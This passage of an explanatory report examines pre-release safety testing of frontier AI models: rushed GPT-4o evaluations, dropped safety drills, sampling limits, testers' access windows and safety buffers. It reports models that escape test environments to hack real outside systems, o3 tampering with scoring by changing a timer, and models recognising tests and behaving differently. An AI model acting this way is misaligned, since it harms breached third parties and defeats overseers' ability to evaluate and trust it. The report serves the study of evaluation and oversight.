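OpenAI also wrote that it had run evaluations "throughout model training and development, including a final sweep before model launch". If the final sweep was the week that the *Post* described, the team already had results from earlier checkpoints, and so had more evidence than "one week of testing" implies. This reading is plausible but unconfirmed, because OpenAI did not say how long the sweep took. It also did not separate the sweep's results from earlier ones, so readers can't tell which scores belong to the model released in May.

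The independent assessments in the card came too late to affect the launch, because METR and Apollo Research did their work after OpenAI had released the text version. METR ran GPT-4o as an agent on 77 tasks, in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and compared it with people working under time limits. Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic *scheming*, meaning secretly working against its developers. Both results were reassuring, but if they had not been, the public would already have had the model. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a promise of outside audits but left the SAG to choose how often, so launching without one in May did not clearly break a rule.

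Critics also complained that OpenAI was late in publishing the scorecard, which they said it had promised in its framework to make public. In May, OpenAI had said only that GPT-4o did not score above medium in any area. It did not publish the grade for each area or the results behind the grades.

That promise was less definite than they suggested. In the framework, OpenAI described the scorecard as the section "in which we will indicate our current assessments" of risk. Because the framework was public, readers could fairly expect to see the grades. But OpenAI gave no date, and the passage on who could see its reports and decisions mentioned only the board and people inside the company.

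The delay still left people outside OpenAI with only one sentence about the testing for nearly three months. Midway through that period, they learned from the *Post* that the testing had been rushed. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, told the *Post* that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their own policies. A scorecard in May would not have settled whether they do, but it would have given critics results to check.

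### Safety drills

In a safety drill, unlike a dry run, a company practises its response to an emergency, such as a worrying test result. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI wanted drills to build "muscle memory" by letting people work out and practise the right default responses. It also wanted to learn how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) was to call for the drills, and OpenAI recommended at least one a year.

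The GPT-4o launch suggests what a useful drill might look like. Two days before a launch party, the company could pretend that a tester has found the new model giving real help with a pathogen. The staff would then have to work out whom to call, how quickly the SAG can meet, and whether the executives will really switch to the fallback. In the rehearsals the representative described, the team practised starting the tests. He did not mention anyone practising the response to a failure, although they had a fallback plan they could have rehearsed.

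OpenAI largely dropped safety drills in April 2025. The main text of version 2 does not mention them, but the tenth item in Appendix A, the list of changes, is to "deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI explained there that it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they work.

The replacement, red-teaming, shows whether an attacker can get past a safeguard, but not whether managers will stop a launch when someone does, which a drill would show. Continuous testing doesn't go stale between one year and the next, but a company could do it very well and still respond poorly to a bad result. Appendix B keeps the fast track for urgent SAG reviews, and Appendix C calls for staff on call around the clock to respond to security incidents and for attack exercises on the company's own systems. These provisions could give security staff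 useful practice, but they don't require executives to rehearse a decision about a dangerous model.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI ever held a safety drill. In its February 2025 update, 14 months after the framework appeared, OpenAI described the scorecard, the SAG and the board's committee as working parts of the system but did not mention drills. Two months later it lowered their priority without saying whether any had taken place. OpenAI may have kept its drills private, but there is no public sign that it followed the yearly recommendation even once. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI included procedures for detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents, and a drill would show whether staff can carry them out in time.

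## What a dry run can and cannot establish

A dry run gives a company evidence about its testing process. A team that rehearses with last year's model can learn whether its software works and its biologists are available, but not whether the new model can help someone make a pathogen, which is the kind of evidence a release decision needs. After a smooth rehearsal, people can easily become too confident in the new model because the process worked.

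### What a rehearsal can show

A dry run can show that the test software runs from start to finish, that two graders give the same mark to the same answer, that the outside experts are free on the right days, and that results reach the people who have to act on them. The strongest argument for a dry run is that testers can use the time they save on repairs to try better prompts or look into an odd result. It can therefore improve the evidence that the real tests produce about the model, although it produces no such evidence itself.

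A team that already has a checkpoint of the new model can do better than this. OpenAI wrote in a safety update that it used red-teamers' findings on GPT-4o to build evaluations from weaknesses in earlier checkpoints. This is early testing more than rehearsal, and the team learns from it where to look first in the release candidate. How much else the team learns depends on how much the model changes afterwards.

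### When the model changes after the rehearsal

Late training can change a model a good deal. Anthropic (2026) found a clear example while investigating incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. It scored models from 1 (best) to 10 on "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. A checkpoint of Claude Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had a median score of 6. Anthropic had trained two versions further from that checkpoint. The one it released scored 4, and the other, which was given more training on respecting limits, scored 2. Testers who had only the checkpoint could not have known which of these versions would be released.

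The tools around a model can change too. According to OpenAI, outside red-teamers for GPT-4o used an internal tool in the first three phases of testing and the full iPhone app only in the last. A new modality is even harder to rehearse. For example, a team can't practise judging how persuasive a new model's voice is by using an older model that can't speak.

It is often reasonable to treat a recent checkpoint as close enough to the final model when little training remains, particularly if the company keeps a safety buffer. But the amount of remaining training is a poor guide on its own, because even a short final stage may teach the model to use tools or to keep going when it is stuck.

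Elicitation raises a related problem, because testers can prepare the prompts that worked best on the old model, but a new ability may need prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *EvalDetectBench* when they measured how well models can tell a test from real use. Questions that drew out the ability well in one model could give results little better than chance in another. They therefore chose the questions separately for each model, by trying every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20 on a fifth of the data and keeping the best.

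A computer can repeat that search when a new model arrives, so the team should practise finding good prompts and treat last year's best ones as a starting point. This works when the candidates are already on a list, but it doesn't help much if the new model's most dangerous ability appears only with a tool or a way of working that isn't on it. Any round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, so the testers won't know what they missed.

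### How many attempts it takes

A dry run can miss an ability that appears only occasionally. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts, the chance that it fails all of 20 independent attempts is 36 per cent (0.95^20). With 100 attempts, that chance falls to 0.6 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | Missed by 20 attempts | Missed by 100 attempts | Missed by 1,000 attempts |
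|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

As a rule of thumb, the number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once is about three divided by the behaviour's rate. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand attempts therefore needs about 3,000 attempts. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each hacking task. If its success rate on a task was 5 per cent, it had about a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten. Because there were many tasks, the overall result is more reliable than the result for any one of them.

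These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If all 100 use the same bad prompt, the extra attempts add very little.

A single run can also be falsely reassuring. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that an internal research model that had broken into a real system stopped once it realised the system was real. When Anthropic later reran the model many times from the same point, the model stopped in only about 5.5 per cent of the runs. The company now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

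A dry run with the old model helps the team fit more attempts into the test week, but the dry-run attempts don't count towards the total for the new model.

Better statistics can help too. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from a small test. For each question, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, which was often tiny but not zero, instead of just recording whether the model gave one. The highest probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows. After a suitable transformation of the probabilities, this rise is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest values and extended it to much larger numbers of questions.

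Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for a sample one-hundredth of the size, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. Across all the settings in which they forecast the worst question, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. It also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones real users will ask, and the misuse tests did not include attackers who adapt to what they learn. The study worked mainly with short answers, whose probabilities take little computation. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, so repeating them a few hundred times would take thousands of hours of running time.

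### Doubtful results and a fixed date

A test week often has enough time for the planned tests but not for investigating unexpected results. If a model does something strange on day four, the testers may need to reread long transcripts, change the conditions and run the test again.

Anthropic's investigation gives some idea of how long this can take. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' values or judgement, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. More than a month later, after changing the evidence at various points in the transcripts and rerunning the models, it concluded that they had tended to disregard signs that the systems were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic had also agreed to give METR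 an extendable eight weeks for an independent investigation. A company that had to decide on a launch after the first week would have relied on the mistaken account.

A company can agree beforehand to treat ambiguous results as bad ones. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it treated mixed biology results as High. The rule saves the time a follow-up would take, but the company must already have the safeguards that a bad result requires. If it doesn't, an ambiguous score will delay the release, and people will be tempted to argue that the score isn't ambiguous.

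A fixed launch date can also tempt reviewers to explain away doubtful results, which is its more worrying effect. Most doubtful results have an innocent explanation, such as a grader's mistake or normal variation. A reviewer who knows that the launch is on Monday has a reason to prefer that explanation, and may do so in good faith. Many staff already expected GPT-4o to pass, which would have made a worrying result look even more like an error. There is no public evidence that this changed any of GPT-4o's grades.

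Other cases in which people resolved doubts in favour of carrying on are better documented, although a launch date was not clearly the cause in any of them. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic compared a version trained on tasks that teach a model to accept failure with a version trained without them. The version without the tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation between earlier training runs. Employees also found that version much more usable, so the company chose it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. It also admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

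OpenAI's staff made a similar judgement before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026. On-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. An internal team had noticed agents using the board a month earlier. The breach followed in July, and OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

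These cases come to light because the judgement turned out to be wrong. Staff presumably dismiss many false alarms correctly, and nobody writes reports about those. Still, the June alert suggests that a dry run cannot ensure proper reporting on its own. A dry run can check that an alert reaches a person, as the June alert did, but that person still has to decide what it means.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a rule OpenAI has since adopted for likely violations of critical security boundaries. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A release process could have a similar rule that an unexplained result stops the launch unless someone explains it by a set time. The team could test the rule in a dry run by inserting an invented doubtful result and watching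 what the reviewers do. The reviewers would have less reason to explain the result away than they would before a real launch, so a good performance would be only mildly encouraging.

### Models that recognise a test

A rehearsed test may also fail because the new model can detect that it is a test. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked the models to tell them apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three closed-source families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest. A team that rehearses with an older model will therefore tend to underestimate how easily the new model can detect the test.

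A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one of the stronger results, which comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it was less likely to say it was in a test, the model misbehaved more in some scenarios. In that paper's own experiments, models rarely mentioned being tested, though they may have noticed without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a higher figure for one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 9 per cent of transcripts.

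*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. The paper also notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That decision seems right even if recognition usually changes little, because the evaluator could not tell whether it had changed the model's behaviour in that case.

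Models don't always behave better when they recognize a test. When Anthropic built a simulation of its incidents, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had said, correctly, that at least some of what they saw was fake. A test can therefore also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in real use, so testers can't correct the scores in only one direction.

Testers can reduce the problem before the launch by using the pipeline that Li and colleagues released to measure how recognisable a set of tests is, then rewriting the most obvious ones. Some models seem to rely a good deal on superficial features to recognise tests. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separated the format of a prompt from its context, the best open model scored only 0.622, and several others fell to about the level of guessing. Frontier models may well use subtler clues,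 so the team would still have to repeat the measurement on the release candidate.

### Would a rehearsal have prevented the incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that models had reached outside systems during safety tests. One case was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Anthropic found four others, involving seven test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in test environments built by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website from a misconfigured Irregular environment. According to Axios, Meta disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing too.

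The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was somewhat different, because the institute had deliberately connected its models to the internet to make the test realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

These incidents happened during the preparations and tests that are supposed to make a release safer. Whether a rehearsal with a weaker model would have exposed a fault first depends on the fault.

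An open internet connection is easy to find if someone looks for it, and Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking all routes to the internet before the evaluations would have helped. Running the tests with a weaker model might not have revealed the problem, because a model that sticks to its assigned target never uses the connection and its scores look normal. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January 2026 and Anthropic began its review in late July, so people ran evaluations in these environments for months, longer than any dry run would last, without noticing.

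Faulty instructions can be even harder to spot with a weak model. In some AISI runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted area. A weak model would probably have failed the task anyway, and a failure from bad instructions looks much like a failure from lack of skill. To find the mistake, someone has to confirm that the task has a solution.

OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, so only a model or person able to find that flaw could have exposed it in a dry run. A successful dry run with a less capable model would have made the environment seem more secure than it was.

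Models varied a lot in their tendency to leave the test area. Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. If AISI had done its dry run with one of those five, it would have seen nothing wrong. This doesn't show that those models were safe, since they averaged only about nine runs each. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, and at that rate nine independent runs would include no misbehaviour about 12 per cent of the time.

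Experience with older models can mislead. AISI explained that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Another dry run with an earlier generation would have supported the old judgement.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to take precautions that amount to a more demanding dry run. They should check before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, and confirm that each task has a solution. Before the evaluation itself, they should also have the model under test look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and without internet access. Testers can do the first two checks weeks before a launch. The third requires the new model, and Anthropic wants testers to do it at length, so it takes up some of the time that a dry run is meant to save.

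### Passing without a catastrophe

The GPT-4o launch does not establish that a week of testing was enough, even if the model passed its tests and no catastrophe followed. The Preparedness team's representative said the team had finished its tests, but a team can finish a set of tests that would have missed a dangerous model.

A launch without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that the release process was good, because a weak model would not have caused one under a good process or a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in 100 is dangerous, and that any dangerous model released by mistake causes a catastrophe. A thorough process catches 95 per cent of dangerous models and a hasty one catches half. Then 99.95 per cent of launches under the thorough process avoid a catastrophe, compared with 99.5 per cent under the hasty one. Someone who initially thought a company was equally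 likely to have either process should be 50.1 per cent confident that it has the thorough one after one launch without a catastrophe, and only about 52 per cent confident after 20.

The passing grade is a bit more informative, though less than it seems, because a model with little ability passes both a good test and a broken one that gives every model a low score. GPT-4o did solve some of the easier hacking tasks, so the software could at least register a success. But testing a weak model can't show whether the team would have found a rare or well-hidden ability in a week.

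A team could check whether its tests catch a dangerous model by rehearsing with one that it knows to be dangerous in the relevant way. After the incidents, Anthropic did this with a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs. The ordinary models' clean results are more informative because the same test caught this version.

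Even so, Mythos 5 was one of the eight models with a clean result. In another of Anthropic's simulations, based on a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs. Anthropic had not tested that kind of situation before release and admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misbehaviour this serious.

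## How much time testers have had since 2024

After the GPT-4o launch, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had committed to allowing more time for testing. Outsiders can't directly check whether it has done so, because OpenAI doesn't publish its internal test schedules. Most of the published figures on testing time are for outside testers, such as METR and the UK's AISI, who often get a model only in the last few weeks before its release.

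### Access before release

The fullest list is in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect the figures from system cards and testers' reports, then spot-checked them, so a few entries may be wrong. The table combines this list with the system cards OpenAI published for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. The last row comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models.

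| Model and release | Tester | Time | Version tested, and remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 6 days and 12 days | Version not stated; METR could not set a confident upper limit on their abilities |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint; "quick experiments" |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Version not stated; METR did most of the work in a single week |
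| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work | First checkpoint arrived 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week each | Early snapshot for AISI; Anthropic called it "fairly short notice" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | First checkpoint on 4 November, preliminary findings ten days later |
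| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Version not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Version not stated; included at least two or three days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Version not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Version not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days | Two checkpoints; Apollo declined to give a formal assessment |
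| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None before release | – |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a testing window of "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods, according to miclchen. Only GPT-5 comes close. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That makes exactly 20 business days if METR kept its access until the day before the release, but it is unclear whether it did. The Code dates from July 2025 and signing it is voluntary, so the earlier windows broke no rule and the later ones may not have either.

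Days of access are also a poor measure of how much testing was done. Testers may spend the first days getting their software to run, and a team of two does less in a week than a team of ten. Access may not be the main limit, since a longer window helps only if the tester has people free to use it. METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download, so no launch date limited its time. It still spent roughly one workday per model on elicitation, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

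Many of these windows also ended so close to the launch that the company had little time to act on the results. METR received its GPT-4.5 checkpoint a week before the release and was still testing it almost until the launch. It finished testing the o1 models three days before their release and shared preliminary GPT-5 results six days before GPT-5's release. A company might adjust a safeguard in six days, but after a bad result on the last day it could only postpone the launch or go ahead anyway.

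### The *Financial Times* report of April 2025

The *Financial Times* reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Chivers's summary in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person involved in testing o3, which OpenAI was about to release, called the haste "a recipe for disaster".

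The main comparison was GPT-4, whose testers had up to six months. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relates one person's recollection that the tests revealed dangerous capabilities two months in, which suggests that a one-month test would have missed them. But testers in 2022 were inventing many of their methods as they went along, and a standard set of questions might now find the same capabilities on the first day.

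OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*.

The GPT-4.5 system card partly supports this reply. OpenAI ran automated preparedness tests throughout training and on early checkpoints, then a final round on the model it launched. It gave GPT-4.5 more than 100 hacking challenges, with 16 attempts at each. Computers can run these attempts in parallel, so a day of testing in 2025 could produce far more evidence than a person typing questions into GPT-4 for a day.

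The same card also shows a drawback of automated testing. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused attacks that people had written against earlier models instead of asking people to attack the new one directly. It reasoned that the old attacks were still difficult enough to be informative. On one set, written against o3-mini alone, o3-mini gave acceptable answers 26 per cent of the time and GPT-4.5 did so 51 per cent of the time. OpenAI was not surprised by o3-mini's low score, since the attacks were designed for it. By the same reasoning, people attacking GPT-4.5 directly would probably have found weaknesses that the old set missed.

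Another complaint concerned tests that are hard to automate. In 2023, OpenAI committed to testing versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse, which requires specialised data, further training and outside experts. The *Financial Times* reported that it had done so only with older, less capable models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI mentioned in its safety report for o3-mini that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve a particular biology task, but gave no such result for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the *Financial Times* that the public deserved to know if OpenAI was not keeping its commitment.

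OpenAI answered that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it followed best practice and documented it openly. Four days after the article, it published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, in which it calls for fine-tuning when it plans to publish a model's weights. This clarified the rule for later models but doesn't explain why results are missing for earlier ones. Faster question sets don't resolve this complaint, because they measure only what a model does as it stands, not what an attacker could turn it into by fine-tuning it.

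OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. METR had spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, though other testers may have had much less time. The US and UK government institutes also had early access, but OpenAI did not say for how long.

### Whether testing time is still shrinking

The fall from six months to a week partly comes from comparing different things. Six months was roughly the whole period in which anyone tested GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the launch, and miclchen found no figure for how long each of them had the model. Each window in the table is the time a single organisation had near the end of development. The Preparedness team ran its final tests of GPT-4o in one week, but outside testing began about ten weeks before the launch. Those ten weeks are the fairer comparison with GPT-4's six months, and they are still much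 shorter.

Comparisons are fairer when they follow one tester with one company. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose within a year from 6 days for o1-preview to 7 for GPT-4.5, 15 for o3 and about 21 for GPT-5, then fell to 14 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. These figures don't show a steady decline since 2024. Most testing periods have lasted between one and three weeks, though the shortest in the table is from 2026.

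This sample is small and probably not representative. miclchen included only models for which someone had published a duration, and many others had outside tests of unknown length. The table also has gaps for the most recent models. OpenAI acknowledged that AISI had limited time to test GPT-6 Astra but gave no figure.

Lack of time probably does not explain why Claude Mythos 5.1 launched without a test by AISI. Anthropic limited the model to selected US organisations because of its capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. eWeek points out that AISI can still find problems in a later review, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. AISI had reported unauthorised actions by the previous version, Mythos 5, only weeks before the launch, which makes the lack of a test harder to justify.

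Even if testers have as much time as before, they may be able to test less in it. They can run a full set of tests in a day on a model that answers questions in seconds, but they need much longer for one that works alone for many hours, as in Anthropic's 2026 incidents. Running more copies at once helps, but someone still has to read the transcripts.

### Testing one version and releasing another

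Companies can give outside testers more time by sharing an earlier checkpoint, but then they may examine a model that the public never uses. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted by Outsource Accelerator, called it "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated". OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final candidates. METR's published results came from the early checkpoints. People looking for dangerous responses to images worked with several near-final checkpoints. OpenAI combined their results, so readers can't tell which apply to the released models.

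Anthropic's experience suggests that differences between checkpoints can matter. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that some snapshots from training did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore based its assessment on the highest score from any snapshot, and did the same for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's claim could still be right, because Anthropic's snapshots came from throughout training and OpenAI may have meant only the last few days. But a company that says two versions are nearly identical should be able to show it by running the same tests on both. OpenAI did part of this in its final sweep on GPT-4.5. METR could not repeat its own work on the later version because it had access only to the earlier checkpoint.

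### Safety reports that came after the model

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card almost three months after releasing the model. It later published the cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 on release day, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5. Some of the supporting evidence still came later. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, METR had not yet published the details of the method behind its headline result.

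Claude Opus 4.6 is a more important case. Anthropic's policy at the time had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.5's test scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. To avoid depending on such judgements, Anthropic promised a *sabotage risk report* for every later frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. The report assesses the risk that a model might work against the company, and the safeguards in place to stop it.

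Opus 4.6 was the first test of that promise. Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) that it had prepared the report and would publish it shortly after the launch. It did so on 10 February, five days after releasing the model. The people deciding on the release presumably had the report in time, and five days is a short delay compared with GPT-4o's. But outsiders could not examine the report until the model was in use, even though Anthropic had offered it as a substitute for a clear test result.

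The card's conclusions about the release also include a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure," so time pressure concerned Anthropic's own testers as well as outsiders.

### What testers could not conclude

The clearest case of a tester running out of time also concerns Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received checkpoints on 24 and 26 January 2026, before the launch on 5 February. According to Anthropic's card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed "would have taken a significant amount of time" and decided not to give a formal assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* probably refers to the same decision, which it attributes to a model recognising its evaluation. If so, Apollo's existing tests were no longer informative, and it had no time to build better ones.

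Apollo's difficulty fits a more general claim in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). With three weeks or less, outside evaluators usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build special software for the model or repeat failed tests, though they can still find obvious weaknesses with basic prompting and red-teaming. METR, for example, had a week with GPT-4.5 and ran it in a scaffold tuned for o1. The results agreed with the figures OpenAI had shared. This was a useful check on those figures but a weak test of how much more GPT-4.5 might do with a scaffold tuned for it.

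Testers can still find problems when their access is short. In its 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1 per cent of all task attempts. On a task to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for instance by changing the timer. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that the model's outputs would not necessarily reveal this.

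METR had only six days to test o1-preview and wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. Lack of time is an obvious possible explanation, but METR's summary does not give a reason. More time might not have been enough. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 both include a warning that outsiders can give only limited safety assurances by testing a fully trained model, however long they have.

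Information from the company can partly make up for short testing time. Before the GPT-5 release, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased the group's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. METR also had more time with GPT-5 than with any other model, so it is hard to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the extra time.

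Few testers have complained publicly about their time, but this is weak evidence that they had enough. OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. Sample contract terms it released in November 2025 also make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor might need OpenAI's permission to reveal how many days it had agreed to. OpenAI has allowed some unflattering remarks into its own system cards, so the review evidently doesn't block all criticism. But testers who want early access to future models also have a reason to soften their criticism.

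## Ways to need less testing time or to get more of it

Instead of rushing its tests, a company that is short of testing days can test the model while it is still in training, act well below the danger level, apply safeguards before the results are clear, release the model to fewer people, or postpone the launch. It can also bring outside evaluators into the company so they don't have to wait for a model that arrives a week before its release. In 2026 OpenAI used several of these methods on one model, GPT-6 Astra.

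### Testing during training

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI called for new tests whenever *effective compute* more than doubled or its researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method, so a lab that learns to train twice as efficiently doubles it even with the same computing power.

A team that has tested several checkpoints starts the final week with working software and earlier scores. If a score rises sharply between two checkpoints, the company can start work on safeguards while training continues.

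The doubling rule spaces the tests badly, though. Suppose a training run uses computing power at a steady rate for 16 weeks, and the team tests the model after week 1 and at every doubling, which means after weeks 2, 4, 8 and 16. Four of the five tests take place in the first half of the run, and the longest gap comes just before the launch, when the model is most capable. A careful team would add tests in the second half, but the rule doesn't require them.

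OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in 2025. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI assesses a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts and threat models justify doing so. If the forecast is too low, OpenAI doesn't run the test that would have corrected it. In its later framework for California and the EU, OpenAI wrote only that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model’s lifecycle".

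According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines also recommend using checkpoints from frontier training runs, after a safety analysis, to attack the sandboxes meant to contain them. A current checkpoint tests a sandbox better than an older, weaker model does, but it is also more likely to escape during the test.

### The safety buffer

A *safety buffer* is the margin between the level at which a lab acts and the level it considers dangerous. Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks the danger level, and a model's score rises by at most 15 points between rounds of testing. The lab must then act at 45, because a model that scores 45 today could reach 60 by the next round.

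The calculation fails if the model improves faster than expected. A model that scores 44 passes the test, but if it then gains 20 points in further training, it reaches 64 and the lab doesn't find out until the next round of testing.

| Score today | Next score if growth is 15 | Next score if growth is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 54 | 59 |
| 42 | 57 | 62 |
| 44 | 59 | 64 |
| 45 | Lab has already acted | Lab has already acted |

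To be safe against growth of 20 points, the lab would have to act at 40. It would also need a wider margin if its testers missed some of what the model could do. If they missed five points, a model that scored 44 would really be at 49, and even the expected growth of 15 would take it to 64.

A buffer saves testing time because a rough result is good enough when the score is far from the action level. If a model scores 20 and the danger level is 60, for example, the lab doesn't need a laboratory study. However, the lab will sometimes apply expensive safeguards to a model that would never have reached the danger level. It also has to estimate growth from earlier models, and that estimate is least reliable when a new method produces a sudden jump. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* identified failure to anticipate such jumps as the biggest danger in OpenAI's 2023 approach.

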